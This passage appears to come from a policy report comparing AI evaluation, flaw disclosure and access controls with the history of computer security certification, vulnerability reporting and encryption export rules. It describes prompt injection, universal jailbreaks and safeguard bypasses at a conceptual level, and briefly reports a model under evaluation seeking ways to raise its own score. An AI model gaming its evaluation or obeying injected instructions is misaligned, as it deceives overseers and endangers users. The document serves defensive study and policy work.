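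Meanwhile, vendors got no credit for some features that buyers wanted. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) pointed out that the Orange Book was poorly matched to commercial needs, especially for integrity, which means preventing improper changes to data. A bank may worry more about who can alter an account balance than about who can read it. The report also found that none of the computers the centre had rated had been tested with network software, although many would be connected to networks. Installing that software formally voided the rating and added untested code that could undermine the computer's security.

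### When vendors choose their examiners

The NSA's centre accepted only American products, so other governments set up their own schemes. Several European countries had the vendor arrange and pay for the evaluation, which *Assurance and Sustainability* calls a "pernicious innovation". Vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. A government could withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but none ever did.

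At the end of the 1990s, the United States and its allies replaced their separate schemes with an international standard, the Common Criteria, which kept the European way of paying and adopted the flexibility that Schell had opposed. A *protection profile* sets out what a particular type of product should do, replacing a single set of ranked requirements. A separate scale, from 1 to 7, indicates how rigorously the laboratory has examined the product. A high number therefore means little unless the buyer also reads the profile, and vendors often write profiles around what they can already do. In one profile for cash machines, the sponsors "elected not to include any security policy". Japanese companies have obtained certificates for fax machines, but Anderson notes that a certified fax machine doesn't encrypt anything and works like any other fax machine.

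Anderson explains such results with a model by economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in which a company chooses a certifier, the certifier may demand improvements, and customers then decide whether to buy. In most cases, the company picks one certifier and resists pressure to improve the product. Suppose that a bank buys certified card terminals and a thief uses a flaw in them to rob a customer. When the customer sues, the bank replies that it followed industry standards and so was not negligent. The certificate protects the bank but not the customer. The manufacturer will do just enough to satisfy the laboratory, and the laboratory just enough to keep its licence, because neither pays for the theft.

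Evaluation works better when the people who pay for it also pay for failures. American insurers set up a testing laboratory in 1894 because they were worried about fires from electric light bulbs, and it later tested locks and alarms as well. But such laboratories now earn much of their income from testing fees, and in the United States they seem reluctant to withdraw a certificate when burglars find a better way to open a lock. Voluntary certificates can even mislead. Ben Edelman found that websites with a seal of approval called Trust-e were more likely than others to try to install malicious software. Dubious companies bought the seal because it was cheap and easy to get, while well-known companies didn't bother.

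Public regulators can lose their independence too. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's engineers take over much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. Two 737 Max airliners then crashed, killing 346 people, because software that relied on a single sensor pushed the nose down when the sensor was wrong. Anderson attributes this partly to the regulator's belief that its role was to support Boeing, by then the only American maker of large aircraft. An AI evaluator might come under similar pressure if its government saw a few companies as national champions.

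Anderson compared the Common Criteria to a rubber crutch, which might win a judge's sympathy or get money out of a gullible government but will not bear serious weight. The comparison is harsh, but the officials who ran the system also came to doubt it. Lipner reports that independent researchers began finding flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, and that certified products did no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main focus, did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Britain stopped sponsoring the scheme in 2019.

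Schaefer instead blames the Orange Book's failure mainly on imprecise wording, a shortage of experienced evaluators and slow decisions, and he still prefers its simple scale of ratings to the "swollen and confusing" Common Criteria. He is probably right that quicker decisions would have kept more vendors in the scheme, but they would not have made people want software that locked them out of their own files.

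### What a test can show

Even a prompt and honest evaluator can learn only so much from testing. If a program has one bug, which affects a fraction E of possible inputs, the chance that it survives t random tests is roughly

p = e^(−Et).

A bug that affects one input in 1,000 has only about one chance in 22,000 of going undetected through 10,000 tests. Testing improves large programs much more slowly than this because they contain many bugs, some very rare. Studies of such programs have found that the chance of a failure on the next test falls only inversely with testing time, so making failures ten times rarer takes ten times as much testing. Engineers sometimes use the rule that a system needs at least a million hours of testing to run for a million hours between failures. A thousand machines could do that much testing in about six weeks.

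The k/t rule comes from conventional software, and a language model may not follow it. Anderson also reports that performance in one environment is a poor predictor of performance in another. This seems at least as relevant to AI, because people use general-purpose models in environments that testers never imagined. Attackers search for failures deliberately, so even an excellent record on random tests is weak evidence that a model will resist attack.

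For this reason, Anderson recommends "hostile review" by people who gain something from finding a flaw. NASA paid contractors a bonus for each bug they found in software for crewed spaceflight. The NSA and Sandia National Laboratories competed to find faults in each other's designs for controlling nuclear weapons. Anderson regards a review by people who want the system to pass as essentially useless. The METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that people who evaluate AI have an additional problem, since the system being tested may itself look for ways to get a better mark.

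### Government testers, state auditors and the White House accord

Arrangements for evaluating AI in 2026 vary, and each avoids some of the old mistakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, makes agreements with companies to test their models before release. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced one such agreement in May, and another with Britain's AI Security Institute. The work is to include testing Microsoft's most advanced models, assessing their safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety.

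These agreements avoid the worst feature of the Common Criteria, because the company cannot shop around for a lenient commercial laboratory. The testers can also concentrate on dangers that matter to the public, such as help with cyber-attacks, without requiring features that customers will refuse to use. But the testers depend on the companies' cooperation, and a government that wants to keep it may hesitate to publish bad results. A test before release also covers only one version of a model. The company may later retrain it, change its instructions or connect it to new tools, much as buyers of computers certified under the Orange Book connected them to networks. Testing alone also does not make developers pay for harm to other people.

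Some critics worry most about delay. Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* quotes Daniel Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who warned that oversight before release could make innovation "move at the speed of Washington". Carvao favours testing that is narrow, expert and fast, with clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Experience with the Orange Book supports both Castro's warning and Carvao's proposal. Orange Book evaluations took years, but much of the delay came from arguments about whether a product deserved a particular grade. Testers can avoid many of those arguments by reporting what a model did and leaving the grade to others.

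California has decided to create a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A registry could help keep out auditors who are incompetent or too accommodating, as long as someone is willing to remove them. The European governments had that power over their laboratories and never used it. A developer that can choose and pay any auditor on the list will still have a reason to look for a lenient one.

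Annual audits deal better with change than a single certificate does, although an AI company can release several models in a year. Their value will also depend on how much the auditors can check for themselves. Anderson observes that almost all large security breaches happen at companies certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, because the auditors have to rely on what the companies tell them. He also reports that faulty or confusing infusion pumps kill large numbers of hospital patients, but the US Food and Drug Administration allotted only about half a day of engineering work to reviewing each device, and its engineers saw only the paperwork. An AI auditor without the time or authority to test a company's systems could also miss serious problems.

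On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Examining the whole company is sensible, because its controls may outlast any one model. The committee also gives specific directors a reason to ask about risks that others might prefer to ignore. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and if each company selects its own auditor, the auditor will depend on a client that could replace it.

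Like the testing agreements, the accord also leaves open who pays when something goes wrong. An audit could make it harder for victims to recover their losses. Qi and colleagues suggested that a court might excuse a developer that had followed best practice, and a developer could use a favourable audit as evidence that it had. Legislators could prevent this by stating that an audit does not settle whether a company was negligent. Companies would then have a reason to want auditors who find problems before anyone is harmed.

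### What other industries suggest

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in industries that already have compulsory security rules. The RAND team reviewed seven regimes by their own count, though their table lists eight, including rules for nuclear power stations, chemical plants, electricity networks, hospitals and companies that handle payment cards. They found that a successful regime needs a capable institution in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. If any of these is weak, more companies fall short of the requirements. The team then compared four approaches for AI.

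| Approach | Likely security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes, and they concern how developers protect their systems from theft and misuse, not how anyone tests a model. But they help to place the arrangements of 2026. The White House accord is closest to the bottom of the table, whereas a state law with real inspections and penalties would be nearer the top. Mitch and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on how dangerous AI is. Strict rules may be worth the burden if AI could cause a catastrophe, while industry certification may be enough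 if the danger is more modest.

The history of the Orange Book is a reason to be cautious about relying on government purchases. The "C2 by '92" requirement persuaded vendors to have their ordinary operating systems evaluated at a fairly low level, but not to build much more secure ones, because the government was too small a part of the market to change how they designed products. Large AI companies also have many private customers, so they may accept a federal requirement that is easy to meet and refuse one that would slow down their main business.

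Payment cards offer a more encouraging precedent for industry certification. The card companies write the security standard for businesses that handle card details, and they can update it more easily than governments updated the Common Criteria. They also have a direct interest in reducing fraud. However, Anderson notes that their rules tend to protect banks more than shops. An AI industry body might likewise reduce its members' losses while neglecting harm to outsiders.

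### Standards that can change

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, has argued for adaptive AI standards, which regulators would revise as the technology and its dangers change. The history of computer certification supports this idea because a fixed list of requirements became outdated even when computers changed more slowly than AI does now. A single list is also hard to apply to AI. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) points out that people disagree on how to define AI and that its possible uses have multiplied.

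The National Research Council's committee worked out a version of this approach in 1991. An independent team would review a product's design before release, because basic design mistakes are expensive to correct later. Users would then report faults in the finished product, and evaluators would use those reports to judge how well the vendor had built it. The product would reach the market sooner, and the vendor could correct it without a completely new evaluation, but the first customers would take a greater risk.

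That trade-off is reasonable for many AI products. If a customer service chatbot gives bad advice about refunds, its owner can compensate people and correct the chatbot. The trade-off is a bad one if the first failure might help someone make a biological weapon, or if the developer has published the model's weights and cannot take them back. In those cases, evaluators need to do more of their work before release, even though they will still miss some flaws, and test again when the developer makes a significant change.

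Adaptive standards could bring back criteria creep, since a company cannot plan if each evaluation may reveal a new requirement. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing changes in advance and explaining which products they affect. They must also watch how companies respond to any measure they choose. Insurers often rely on Bitsight, a private company that scores businesses by searching the internet for unpatched computers and other signs of weakness. Anderson thinks these scores have brought more honesty than most official schemes. But some companies have become less willing to sponsor hacking competitions for schools, because the deliberately vulnerable computers that pupils attack can reduce the sponsor's score by more than 10 per cent.

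### Did a partial standard raise the floor?

Lipner thinks that on balance the Orange Book did more harm than good, partly because it diverted researchers into work that customers never used. Its defenders can fairly reply that critics compare it with an ideal, and Lipner accepts that it looks better as an attempt to make ordinary products less bad. Most major vendors sought a C2 rating for their operating systems, and the features it required, such as individual accounts and control over who can open a file, are common today, though he leaves open whether vendors would have added them anyway. The scheme also made vendors more aware of security.

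The case for a minimum standard is stronger if the requirements are cheap and clearly useful. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme concentrates on basic precautions and charges £300 for a validated self-assessment. A company that meets the standard is less likely to be breached by a careless attacker, though it may still be unable to stop a skilled one. A similar minimum for AI developers could include controlling who can copy model weights, letting outsiders test for the most serious dangers and keeping records that investigators can use after an incident. Small developers could meet some of these requirements at little expense, and buyers could understand them.

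A minimum security standard becomes dangerous when people mistake meeting it for a guarantee of security. Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating, but Schaefer observed that it still needed regular patches against malicious software from the internet.

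## Can flaws in AI models be reported and repaired like software vulnerabilities?

Microsoft patched Windows NT partly because outsiders kept finding flaws in it and telling the company or the public. Software companies now have routine ways to receive such reports, fix the flaws and warn customers, and several groups want AI developers to do the same. Much of the reporting process carries over to AI, but repair is harder because blocking one use of a flaw in a model often leaves the flaw in place.

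### How software companies came to accept reports

In the early 1990s, vendors of commercial software often didn't fix flaws that were reported to them privately, since fixes cost money and customers didn't know about the flaws. Some vendors threatened to sue the people who reported them. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had accepted reports and passed them to vendors since 1988, but researchers complained that it kept flaws secret while vendors did nothing. Many turned to *full disclosure*, publishing all the details immediately, often on a mailing list called Bugtraq.

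L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, became the best-known critics of the vendors. The group mocked companies that dismissed flaws as theoretical with its motto, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992". In May 1998 seven members testified to a US Senate committee under their hacker names and said they could make the internet unusable within 30 minutes. The testimony didn't oblige any company to fix anything, but it helped establish hackers as people officials should listen to.

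Full disclosure made it hard for vendors to ignore a flaw, but it also gave criminals the details on the same day as everyone else. The compromise, which is now usual, was coordinated disclosure, in which a flaw is reported privately to the vendor and published after an agreed time. In 2000 CERT/CC adopted a default limit of 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in many companies' products, has generally allowed 90 days since 2014. The private period gives defenders a head start, and the deadline stops the vendor from delaying publication indefinitely.

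People also needed a common way to identify each flaw. Two security products might use different names for the same one, so a customer couldn't tell whether one patch dealt with both warnings. In 1999 the non-profit MITRE began the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw its own number. By June 2021 the US government database built on this list had 165,474 entries and was growing by about 18,000 a year, according to Dempsey and Grotto's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*. A separate scoring system rates each flaw's severity, which helps a company with hundreds of flaws decide which to fix first.

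Bug bounties, which are payments for valid reports, gave researchers a reason to tell vendors about flaws they might otherwise have sold or kept to themselves. The browser company Netscape offered one in 1995, and the US government launched its first, "Hack the Pentagon", in 2016. A bounty is of little use without staff to handle the reports, and Dempsey and Grotto warn that some organisations invite reports before they have that staff.

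Researchers still risked prosecution or a lawsuit, because American law restricts what a person may do on someone else's computer without authorisation. A *safe harbour* is a promise that people who follow a company's rules in good faith will not face legal action. The Justice Department published guidance on writing such policies in 2017, and in 2022 it told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Ignoring reports had meanwhile become risky for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought cases against the phone maker HTC and the camera maker TRENDnet, alleging among other things that they lacked an adequate process for handling researchers' reports.

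### Proposals to include AI

In 2021 Dempsey and Grotto proposed that existing disclosure policies should cover AI. They argued that an AI model is software and that attacks on it, like other attacks, harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. In *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, Dempsey (2021) wrote that if cyber security rules name AI separately, officials may treat it as a separate subject, but if the rules don't name it, many people will assume it is exempt. He and Grotto recommended that everyone assume the rules apply to AI, and that agencies also say so explicitly for the time being. For example, CISA could announce that its 2020 directive requiring federal agencies to have disclosure policies covers their AI systems.

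Dempsey and Grotto also identified the main weakness of their proposal. Coordinated disclosure relies on the vendor being able to fix the flaw while the researcher waits to publish. For many flaws in machine learning, nobody knew of a fix, so waiting would not help. They concluded that owners of AI systems would more often have to limit the damage or stop using them.

Other proposals broadened what people could report. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, whether or not an attacker could use it. For example, a hiring model that marks down applicants from one district would qualify. Because a vendor may reply that the model works as intended, the proposal adds an adjudication process to decide which reports are valid. That seems workable for a hiring model with a written purpose, but a general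 chatbot's purpose is so broad that adjudicators would have little basis for deciding. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* described the process as untested and announced a trial of parts of it at a public red-teaming event.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends three measures for general-purpose AI: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for researchers, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. Many products may depend on the same model, so a flaw may affect several companies, a problem that the shared system addresses but a single company's bounty cannot.

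Later in 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) considered reports of *safeguard bypasses*, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Their collaboration, which AISI announced in *From bugs to bypasses*, suggested principles for programmes that pay for reports and for those that only accept them. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, they started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for software vulnerabilities and drew on AISI's experience of judging a red-teaming contest. They warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable work, and that developers should have good basic security first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

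### What developers accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 40 per cent paid bounties, 16 per cent had a disclosure policy without payment, and 8 per cent gave only a contact address. The other 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Tripadvisor was the first to mention them, in 2018, and it did so to exclude them from its policy.

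The table shows how often these policies explicitly included or excluded some common types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions the user has no permission to take | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model without permission | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

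The numbers are small, but companies clearly prefer reports of problems that would count as a security breach in any software. Piao and colleagues think this is reasonable up to a point, because a leak of customer data is equally serious whether it comes through a database or a chatbot. They compare harmful output with spell-checking. Nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter, so the public is asking AI companies to prevent a kind of harm that other software companies have seldom had to answer for.

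A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had such a policy, yet it patched a prompt injection flaw that could let an attacker run code. But researchers would have trouble predicting from these policies which reports a company wants. The policies also exclude many of the problems that become public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these companies, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database probably exaggerates this gap because it relies heavily on news stories, and journalists are more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a stolen model.

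Jailbreaks were still difficult to report in August 2026, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and both men were campaigning for change. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a clear route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

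These agreements keep the private period of coordinated disclosure but remove the deadline. Some secrecy is justified because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer blocks it. But a permanent ban prevents researchers from telling the public how long the repair took, and may stop them from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a narrower rule. Researchers would keep the exact prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the finding in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately.

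Anthropic already had something close to this for cyber-attacks. Anyone could report a cyber jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other developers about it, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The company didn't pay for these reports. It set up the channel after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged jailbreak, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to outside pressure. If they are right, Anthropic changed for much the same reason software vendors did in the 1990s.

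Legal protection is also uneven. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of the others. But the clause may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks if the policy excludes jailbreaks. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* largely removed the fear that breaking a website's terms of service is a federal crime, so researchers may have more reason to worry about losing an account or facing a civil claim. Companies have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid recording risks because the record could later help a victim prove negligence. The FTC's cases against HTC and TRENDnet suggest that one remedy is to make ignoring a report at least as risky as accepting it.

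### A database bug and a chatbot leak

Better policies would bring in more reports, but developers would still have to act on the reports. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that attempts to adapt existing processes to AI security are "doomed to fail" because AI systems differ too much from ordinary software. One way to test this claim is to follow two flaws through the same process.

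Suppose a researcher finds a software vulnerability and a flaw in an AI model on the website of an online shop. Text typed into the search box can reach the shop's database as a command, which lets a stranger read customers' addresses. This is called *SQL injection*, after the language programs use to give commands to databases. The shop also has a chatbot that runs on a language model trained by another company. A certain kind of input sometimes makes the chatbot repeat private passages from the model's training text.

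The two reports are similar in that both describe a loss of confidentiality. For the database bug, the researcher names the page, the software version and the input. The chatbot report needs more detail, including the model version, the settings and the instructions the shop gave it. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that reports could reuse *model cards*, which developers already write to describe a model's purpose and performance. A standard form would solve most of the difficulty at this stage.

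An engineer at the shop can reproduce the database bug by entering the same text and getting the same addresses. The chatbot may give a different answer each time, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Suppose that the private passages appear in 5 per cent of attempts. If the engineer tries the input 20 times, the chance of seeing nothing wrong is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36,

so more than a third of such checks would wrongly dismiss the report. The engineer would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the leak at least once. Meta's policy, as Piao and colleagues quote it, rejects problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". That rule saves time with ordinary bugs, but here it could exclude a leak that an attacker's script would find within minutes. A fairer rule would ask how often the failure occurs and in how many attempts.

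Outsiders face a further obstacle because the model and its training data are usually trade secrets. Bieringer and colleagues propose demonstrating the flaw's underlying cause on a public model with different data, so that other developers could check their own models without seeing the original. This works only if someone has correctly identified the cause, which Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible.

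The shop owns the page, so it is fairly clear that it should repair the database bug. If the fault is in a shared software library, the library's maintainers can correct it, and everyone else who uses it can be alerted through a CVE number. Responsibility for the chatbot is less clear, because the shop chose the model and wrote its instructions, the developer trained it, and someone else may have supplied the text. Bieringer and colleagues note that people in organisations tend to assume that security is another team's job. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies like the shop either pass reports on to the model's developer or tell researchers whose model they use.

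Some flaws have no single owner. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, whose work Dempsey and Grotto describe, considered whether flaws in machine learning could be given CVE numbers. They thought this more feasible for flaws in a particular model, which usually has an owner, than for a weakness in a widely used training method, which doesn't. A universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, may also work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, described such jailbreaks as coordination problems that a single vendor cannot solve. Software has a similar problem, and CERT/CC has spent decades coordinating repairs among vendors whose products share a flaw.

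The two flaws differ most in how they can be repaired. The shop can fix its search page with a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text only as something to look up, even if it contains a command. The chatbot's developer could add a filter that blocks the private passages, but a slightly altered copy might get through. It could train the model to refuse the reported input, but a different input might still recover the passages. The surest repair would be to remove the passages from the training data and retrain the model, which would be extremely expensive for a large model.

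Checking the database repair is also straightforward, because an engineer can inspect the code and confirm that every query on the page keeps commands and text separate. After the chatbot's repair, 59 clean attempts would show only that the leak probably occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts with that input. Establishing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean attempts. These tests would reveal little about other inputs, and the next round of training might bring the fault back, so developers need to keep old reports and repeat the tests on each new version. A repair that reduces the rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent raises the average number of attempts an attacker needs from 20 to about 200, which is an improvement but not what a software engineer would normally call a fix.

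### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to older attacks in which a computer treats an outsider's data as instructions. He had noticed colleagues with experience of website security making this mistake.

A database can handle commands and data separately, so a programmer can enforce the separation. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the message as data and train the model to give it less authority, but the model may still follow instructions in it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He is particularly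 sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can reword a message in endless ways.

He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. If the confusion is permanent, the designer should limit what a confused model can do. One simple rule is that when a model reads something from another person, its privileges should drop to that person's. The email assistant described earlier could summarise a stranger's message, but ordinary software would stop it from forwarding invoices while it did so, because the stranger has no right to them.

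This kind of repair is much more like a software patch than retraining is. An engineer can check that the restriction applies, and it holds even when an attack misleads the model. Being able to make such repairs also helps explain why companies readily accept reports of unauthorised actions and leaked data, since ordinary access controls can often solve these problems. But the restriction makes the assistant less useful. An owner who wants it to read suppliers' emails and pay their bills is asking it to use her privileges on the basis of other people's messages. David C says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

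Restricting privileges helps much less with jailbreaks, because the answer itself may be harmful. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without access to anyone's files. The developer has to rely on safeguards such as filters and monitoring, which must recognise dangerous content and can make mistakes.

### The comparison with memory safety

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on language models with an older software problem, memory safety errors. Programs written in languages such as C can write data outside the memory set aside for it. If a list has room for 100 numbers, a faulty program may write a 101st and overwrite whatever is stored next to the list. An attacker can sometimes use such an error to take control of the computer. Memory safety errors account for about 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities, despite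 decades of work on defences.

They see a similar contest over language models. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests through *fine-tuning*, a shorter period of training after the model has acquired most of its abilities. This adds security to a system designed without it, and the training cannot cover every input the model can respond to. Attackers find a gap, developers close it, and attackers look for another. New attacks usually take far fewer resources to develop than new defences. For 22 months, one short phrase could override developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models.

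Programmers can avoid most memory safety errors by using a language such as Rust or Python, which prevents them in ordinary code. They can also prove mathematically that a program has no such errors, but this is slow and expensive. Williams-King and colleagues illustrate the price of high reliability with a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year. A program of that size would contain 6,000 to 20,000 bugs at the usual rate of 15 to 50 per 1,000 lines, but only about four at NASA's rate of 0.01 per 1,000.

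The comparison with software supports Williams-King and colleagues' call for models with safety built in from the start, but it helps much less with how to build them. Safe programming languages existed long before most companies adopted them, so the software industry's problem was largely cost and habit. Nobody has yet produced an equivalent of those languages for language models. Williams-King and colleagues point to research on AI systems with mathematical guarantees, but these face the same difficulty as proofs of alignment, because nobody has stated exactly what the system must not do.

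The history of memory errors also gives some reason to favor disclosure. Companies have spent decades patching these errors one at a time, and the patches have made their customers safer even though this type of error persists. Each patch at least removes an error from one part of the program. The value of reporting a jailbreak depends on whether repairing it also stops other jailbreaks.

### How much one report can repair

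Google has said that reports to a disclosure programme are the wrong way to fix jailbreaks, because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. It asks users to report bad answers through the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and say some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. But research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it examined. All of these jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

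Suppose a model has 200 universal jailbreaks and researchers report 20. If each repair blocks only the reported jailbreak, 180 remain, and an attacker who finds one of the 200 at random has a 90 per cent chance that it still works. If the 200 fall into four families of 50, and one example is enough to block a family, four reports, one from each family, could stop them all. Real defences probably lie between these cases. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) described tests by the AI Security Institute in which safeguards had improved, although every system could still be bypassed in some way. This suggests developers can make attacks harder, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from outside reports.

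Bieringer and colleagues want to change reporting so that it collects evidence of which weaknesses attackers are using. Almost every model is vulnerable to the known types of attack, so another report that a model can be fooled adds little. Developers also cannot test every possible input and need to know where to begin. The researchers also propose *disclosure datasets*, in which organisations pool harmful inputs and release them in batches. Each developer could then use the whole collection the next time it strengthens a model, without investigating each input separately.

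"Doomed to fail" seems too strong, because the remedies they recommend all have precedents in software security. These are version numbers, records of the components in each system, and an independent body to oversee reporting. The CVE list also includes flaws in AI software such as TensorFlow, a widely used program for building models. Their argument is much stronger against using CVE unchanged for weaknesses that nearly all models share.

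An independent body would also help with developers' conflict of interest in judging how severe a flaw is. Developers mostly grade jailbreak reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a failure minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would grade reports by a common standard, warn every affected developer, set a time limit and publish figures on how long repairs take. Parts of this already exist. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, though it still depends on developers being willing to respond.

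A time limit would be useful even for a flaw with no permanent repair. When it expired, the developer could state what it had changed, how often the failure still occurred in tests and which uses it advised against, without publishing the inputs that cause the failure. The shop could then decide whether to keep its chatbot. If the developer has published the model's weights, an attacker can keep using the old version after a corrected one comes out, so a time limit helps less and reports are most useful before release.

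## Should powerful models be restricted as encryption and intrusion tools were?

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, so some developers and officials want to restrict access from the start. Governments have previously restricted software that can both protect and harm people. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of encryption, and since 2013 a group of states has controlled trade in tools for breaking into computers. Opponents of limits on AI often cite encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which fought the encryption controls, argues that limits on AI models raise the same concerns about free speech. But the models that alarmed governments in 2026 were unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so in some ways they resemble intrusion tools more than encryption.

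### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American law classed it as a munition until 1996, and the government readily approved exports only if the software used short keys, usually of 40 bits. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found such a key in eight days with about 120 workstations. Three years later EFF built a machine for under $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It could have tried every 40-bit key in

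2^40 / (9 × 10^10) ≈ 12 seconds.

Browser makers offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and 40-bit encryption to almost everyone else. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a machine that could try every 40-bit key in about ten seconds would need about 10^20 years to try every 128-bit key.

Officials wanted American intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign messages. They also wanted access for the police at home, so in April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and the police could combine the halves with legal authority. With each call the chip sent a block of data that let officials recover the key, and the receiving chip worked only if the block passed a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a caller could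 try random blocks until one passed. This took 65,536 tries on average, which his equipment could make in under an hour. The call would then be strongly encrypted, and the police could not decrypt it. Few people bought Clipper telephones.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a district judge held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeal court ruled by two votes to one that the licensing system was unlawful, because officials could hold up publication without firm deadlines or adequate review by a court. The court then withdrew that opinion to hear the case again, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The case helped establish that code is speech, but it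 left no binding appeal ruling against the export controls.

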